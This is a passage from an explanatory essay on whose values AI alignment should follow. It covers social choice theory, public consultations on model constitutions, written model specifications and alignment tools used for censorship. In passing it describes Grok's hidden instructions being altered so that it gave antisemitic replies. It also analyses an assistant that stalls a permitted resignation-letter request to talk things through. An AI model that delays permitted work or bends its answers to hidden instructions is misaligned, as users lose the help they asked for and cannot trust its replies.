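The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but Harsanyi argued that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider each equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the assumptions. If one person can't fully compare a career with a friendship, comparing one person's gain with another's loss is harder still, and utility theory alone doesn't provide a scale for the comparison.

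Voting avoids the need for such a scale because it uses only people's rankings. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the only method of combining rankings of three or more options that meets a few modest conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. The method must work whatever people's rankings are and produce a consistent overall ranking. It must also put A above B if everyone does, and its ranking of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two.

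Practical voting methods do not satisfy the last condition, and the choice of method can change the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, which can be read as a vote on three replies to a request.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting methods pick three different winners from the same rankings. Under Borda count, a reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the replies two at a time. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven, so the results form a cycle. The method discards the narrowest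 victory, A's over B, which leaves B first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that developers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons are using something close to Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that some love and others hate, so it can make a model bland. Many developers reduce the ratings for each pair to a majority verdict before training. In the idealized case, this changes the method to one that counts how many other replies each reply beats.

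Halpern and colleagues also describe a problem with near-copies. Suppose that 55 per cent of people prefer a secular reply to a religious one, so the secular reply wins when these are the only two. Then a slightly worse-written copy of the religious reply is added, which everyone ranks just below the original. The secular reply still beats each religious reply 55 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 55 per cent. The original religious reply beats the secular reply 45 per cent of the time and its copy every time, which raises its average to 72.5 per cent and makes it the winner. Because language models produce many near-copies, the sampling of replies can change whose values prevail.

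These results are a reason to choose the method openly rather than give up on collective decisions, since a developer that doesn't deliberately choose a method still uses one. Conitzer and colleagues point out that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgments, has compared the strengths and weaknesses of such methods for decades.

### Asking the public

Two companies have asked members of the public about the rules their models should follow. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 adults broadly representative of the United States. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers turned the statements that had broad support across opinion groups into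 a constitution, a list of principles for training a model.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two documents overlapped by about half, and the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

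The exercise shows that a developer can train a model on public input without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence about contested values, because the organizers left out statements that divided the participants. The participants also voted on statements without discussing them, so the result is closer to a poll than to deliberation.

OpenAI began with pilot studies, reporting in February 2025 that around 1,000 people had reviewed its models' behaviour and its proposed rules. It acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. That August it described another study, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible replies to contested requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those its Model Spec implied, found that they mostly agreed, and considered changes where they didn't. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) attribute several clarifications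 in the September 2025 version of the Model Spec to this process.

In both cases the company chose the participants, framed the task and decided what to do with the answers. A thousand people is enough to estimate the majority view in a country, but not to represent small groups or many countries well. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that on questions where reasonable people disagree, crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutional AI give neither enough reason to think the resulting answers are correct nor enough political legitimacy to impose them on people who object.

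Supporters of public input can reply that a limited consultation is better than none, and that legitimacy can grow if people can challenge the result. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats alignment as a problem of governance and calls for institutions through which the people affected can contest decisions. A one-off survey doesn't provide such institutions. Even a binding vote would leave the minority living with a model that the majority chose, so some individual claims would need protection.

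### Experts, law and human rights

Experts could set the standard where most people lack relevant knowledge. Few would want a vote to decide the safe dose of a medicine. But on moral questions, people disagree about who the experts are, and choosing them requires a moral judgment. Deferring to experts is therefore easier to defend on the facts in a model's reply than on the values the reply expresses.

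Law has the advantage that courts and legislatures already exist to make and revise it, and in a democracy citizens have some control over it. But laws differ between countries, and some are oppressive. Gabriel argues that governing a territory doesn't give someone the right to decide how AI treats people there.

Human rights offer a more universal standard. They have justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, so an assistant that respected them wouldn't be imposing a single philosophy. However, the rights with the widest support are protections against harm, which rule out some actions but give little guidance about the rest. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance about what to pursue but have less support. Human rights doctrine also mainly concerns how states treat individuals, so it doesn't translate directly into instructions for an assistant.

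Agreement on general principles can hide further disagreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words mean and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

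Human rights are a strong basis for deciding what a model must never do, and they need not answer every question to serve that purpose. But both secular and religious comfort respect a grieving user's rights, so this standard can't measure the difference that remains between them once harmful content is removed.

### Fair principles and the assistant's role

Some philosophers look for principles that people could accept despite their disagreements. Gabriel adapts a thought experiment by John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they would probably want AI to be safe and to allow for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out.

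Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, argue that neither following human intentions nor being helpful, honest and harmless gives an AI system enough guidance. According to an abstract of the argument from the University of Oxford, both approaches also neglect the need to justify a system's operation to the people it affects. On this view, a model should follow principles that result from fair processes, so the user is only one of the people whose claims matter.

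Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want people to negotiate the standards, but they tie the standards to a system's role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and it respects the values behind a request even when they conflict with the request. It lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, and might refuse to harm them directly.

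This standard matches developers' training methods more closely than the usual talk of preferences does. Raters usually judge how well a reply follows an instruction or avoids harm, which means judging how well the model performs a role. Developers seldom ask them which reply they would want in their own lives. The standard would also explain why participants in PRISM cared more about factual, fluent and helpful answers than about sharing a model's values.

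One difficulty is that people may disagree about the assistant's role. A doctor's duties rest on a long history of practice, training and law, but a general assistant may act as a tutor, secretary, critic and confidant in one afternoon. When a user asks for a letter, people who see the assistant as a secretary will want it written at once, but those who see it as a confidant may want it to ask what happened.

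Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several replies to the worry that agreement will fail:

- Developers can use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, which avoids negotiating every detail.
- When a system has little effect on anyone else, people who disagree can use different systems.
- When a system could do serious harm to others, people have a strong reason to agree at least on minimum safety standards.
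- Agreeing on norms should be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

The point about separate systems is the most useful for permitted answers, because two people can have assistants that give different advice about grief without imposing on each other. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, since a developer trying to predict what people would agree to may mistake its own views for theirs.

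### The developer's written specification

In practice, developers most directly apply their own standard. If they write it down as a specification rather than relying on unwritten habits, people can compare a model's behaviour with it, tell whether something is a mistake or a deliberate choice, and argue for a change. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act requires signatories to provide a written specification.

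OpenAI's Model Spec contains hard rules, which users can't override, and defaults, which they can. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the hard rules first, then instructions from OpenAI, then those from the business that built the product, and then those from the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write it, and would violate the specification if it first asked the user to justify the business ethically.

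The defaults include an objective point of view, which a user can change with an explicit instruction. Tone is easier to change, since the model can infer it from context. OpenAI is stricter about objectivity so that a model doesn't quietly adjust its account of the facts to suit each user. It has also promised not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists its five central values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

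The new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 also makes neutrality the default. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should give balanced information, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer its own opinion, much as a judge or civil servant would. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, but care about their long-term wellbeing too.

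The companies differ more over where a model's restraint should come from. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, which it doesn't want its models to pursue on their own initiative. Anthropic relies more on giving Claude good values and judgment, within a few absolute limits and with a high priority on human oversight. A user with an ordinary request may see little difference. When no rule covers a request, OpenAI's approach gives more weight than Anthropic's to what the user or business intended, and less to the model's ethical judgment.

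Neither approach removes values from the answers. A neutral account of abortion suits users who want to hear both sides but disappoints those who think one side defends a grave wrong. The American studies of political slant suggest that many users prefer neutrality on political questions, which supports making it the default for those questions, but not for requests for comfort or personal advice.

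The central objection is that a company with its own commercial and legal interests wrote the document. OpenAI lists keeping its "license to operate" among the specification's goals. Written principles also leave a lot undecided. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines alignment discretion as annotators' freedom to decide which reply better fits the principles, and proposes ways to measure it in two preference datasets. The paper argues that this discretion is excessive and mostly unscrutinized, and warns of "alignment-washing", in which the alignment process creates a false impression of ethical compliance.

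Developers can reply that somebody has to make these decisions before a model can answer anyone, and that publishing them at least lets people criticize them. This is a good argument for publishing specifications, but a model that followed its specification perfectly would still match its users' values only as well as the specification did.

### The censor's toolkit

The methods for removing harmful content work under any standard of what counts as harmful. In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. A filter that deletes bomb-making instructions can also delete accounts of a historical event, and models can be trained to refuse requests to criticize a government as easily as requests for poison. Ball and Hackemann distinguish censorship, which withholds information, from manipulation, which distorts what users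 believe.

Each method suits a different censor. Filtering pretraining data is expensive and requires control of the whole training process, but it changes what a model knows. Preference training costs less and still alters the model itself. Hidden instructions and output filters are the cheapest to change but the most superficial. Better classifiers make all these methods more precise for anyone who uses them, including censors.

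China is the clearest case of a government setting the standard. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or the state's authority. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the regulator has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A model that complied would do well on a safety test written by the regulator, but a survey of users who wanted to discuss those subjects could show that its values differ greatly from theirs.

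Democratic governments have also tried to influence models' values. In July 2025, a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Ball and Hackemann describe pressure from the Trump administration to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. EU law instead has rules against manipulative uses of AI and requires training methods to be disclosed to the authorities.

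Companies can use the same tools. Ball and Hackemann describe how Grok's behaviour changed quickly after Elon Musk publicly promised to correct answers he disagreed with. The changes apparently came from Grok's hidden instructions, and some also led to antisemitic replies. A country with a large market can also affect users elsewhere, because a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest rules to everyone than to maintain separate versions.

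It isn't always obvious which uses count as misuse, because societies draw the line between free speech and hate speech in different places. Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors against the interests of users who have no say. The human rights test is clearer. The second test needs a threshold, because almost any commercial default could favor a company's interests over its users' to some degree.

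Some people would abandon such controls. A word processor doesn't check whether its user is writing an extremist pamphlet, and a libertarian might ask why an assistant should. On this view, methods of evading safety training usefully protect against censorship. Others think the danger is exaggerated, because governments can already ban models outright and courts in liberal democracies can protect free speech.

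Ball and Hackemann reject both conclusions. Models without safeguards could help criminals and have already contributed to serious harm to vulnerable users, so somebody has to set some limits. Courts can help only where they are independent and can enforce their decisions. The researchers instead recommend disclosing training practices to independent auditors, testing models for suppressed information, and preserving competition so users have alternatives. These measures would make it easier for users to find out whose values a model follows and to switch models if those values don't suit them, though they wouldn't decide whose values are right.

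### One request under four standards

One dilemma that Mitic and colleagues used shows how much the choice of standard matters. After a bad day at work, a user asks an assistant to write a resignation letter. The assistant suggests talking through the decision before it writes the letter. The table shows how this reply rates by four standards.

| Standard | Relevant fact | Is the reply aligned? |
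|---|---|---|
| The user's present preference | The user asked for a letter | No |
| The user's considered preference | Whether the user is later glad of the delay | Unknown until later |
| The views of US adults | 64.1 per cent of participants favoured this reply | Yes by majority vote |
| OpenAI's specification | Models should normally follow permitted instructions | Probably not |

Even for US adults, the verdict depends on how their choices are turned into a standard. If a model should give each reply as often as participants chose it, a model that always gave this reply would be 0.36 from their choices, because 35.9 per cent of participants wanted the letter written as asked.

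The reply is not dangerous under any of these standards, and a harm filter would pass it. Two researchers who apply different standards could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it was aligned.

The assistant might reduce the conflict by writing the letter and suggesting that the user wait until morning to send it. Not every dispute has such a compromise. If a user asks whether abortion is wrong, the assistant can give one side's answer, the other side's, or a summary of both, and whichever it gives, some people will consider it a failure.
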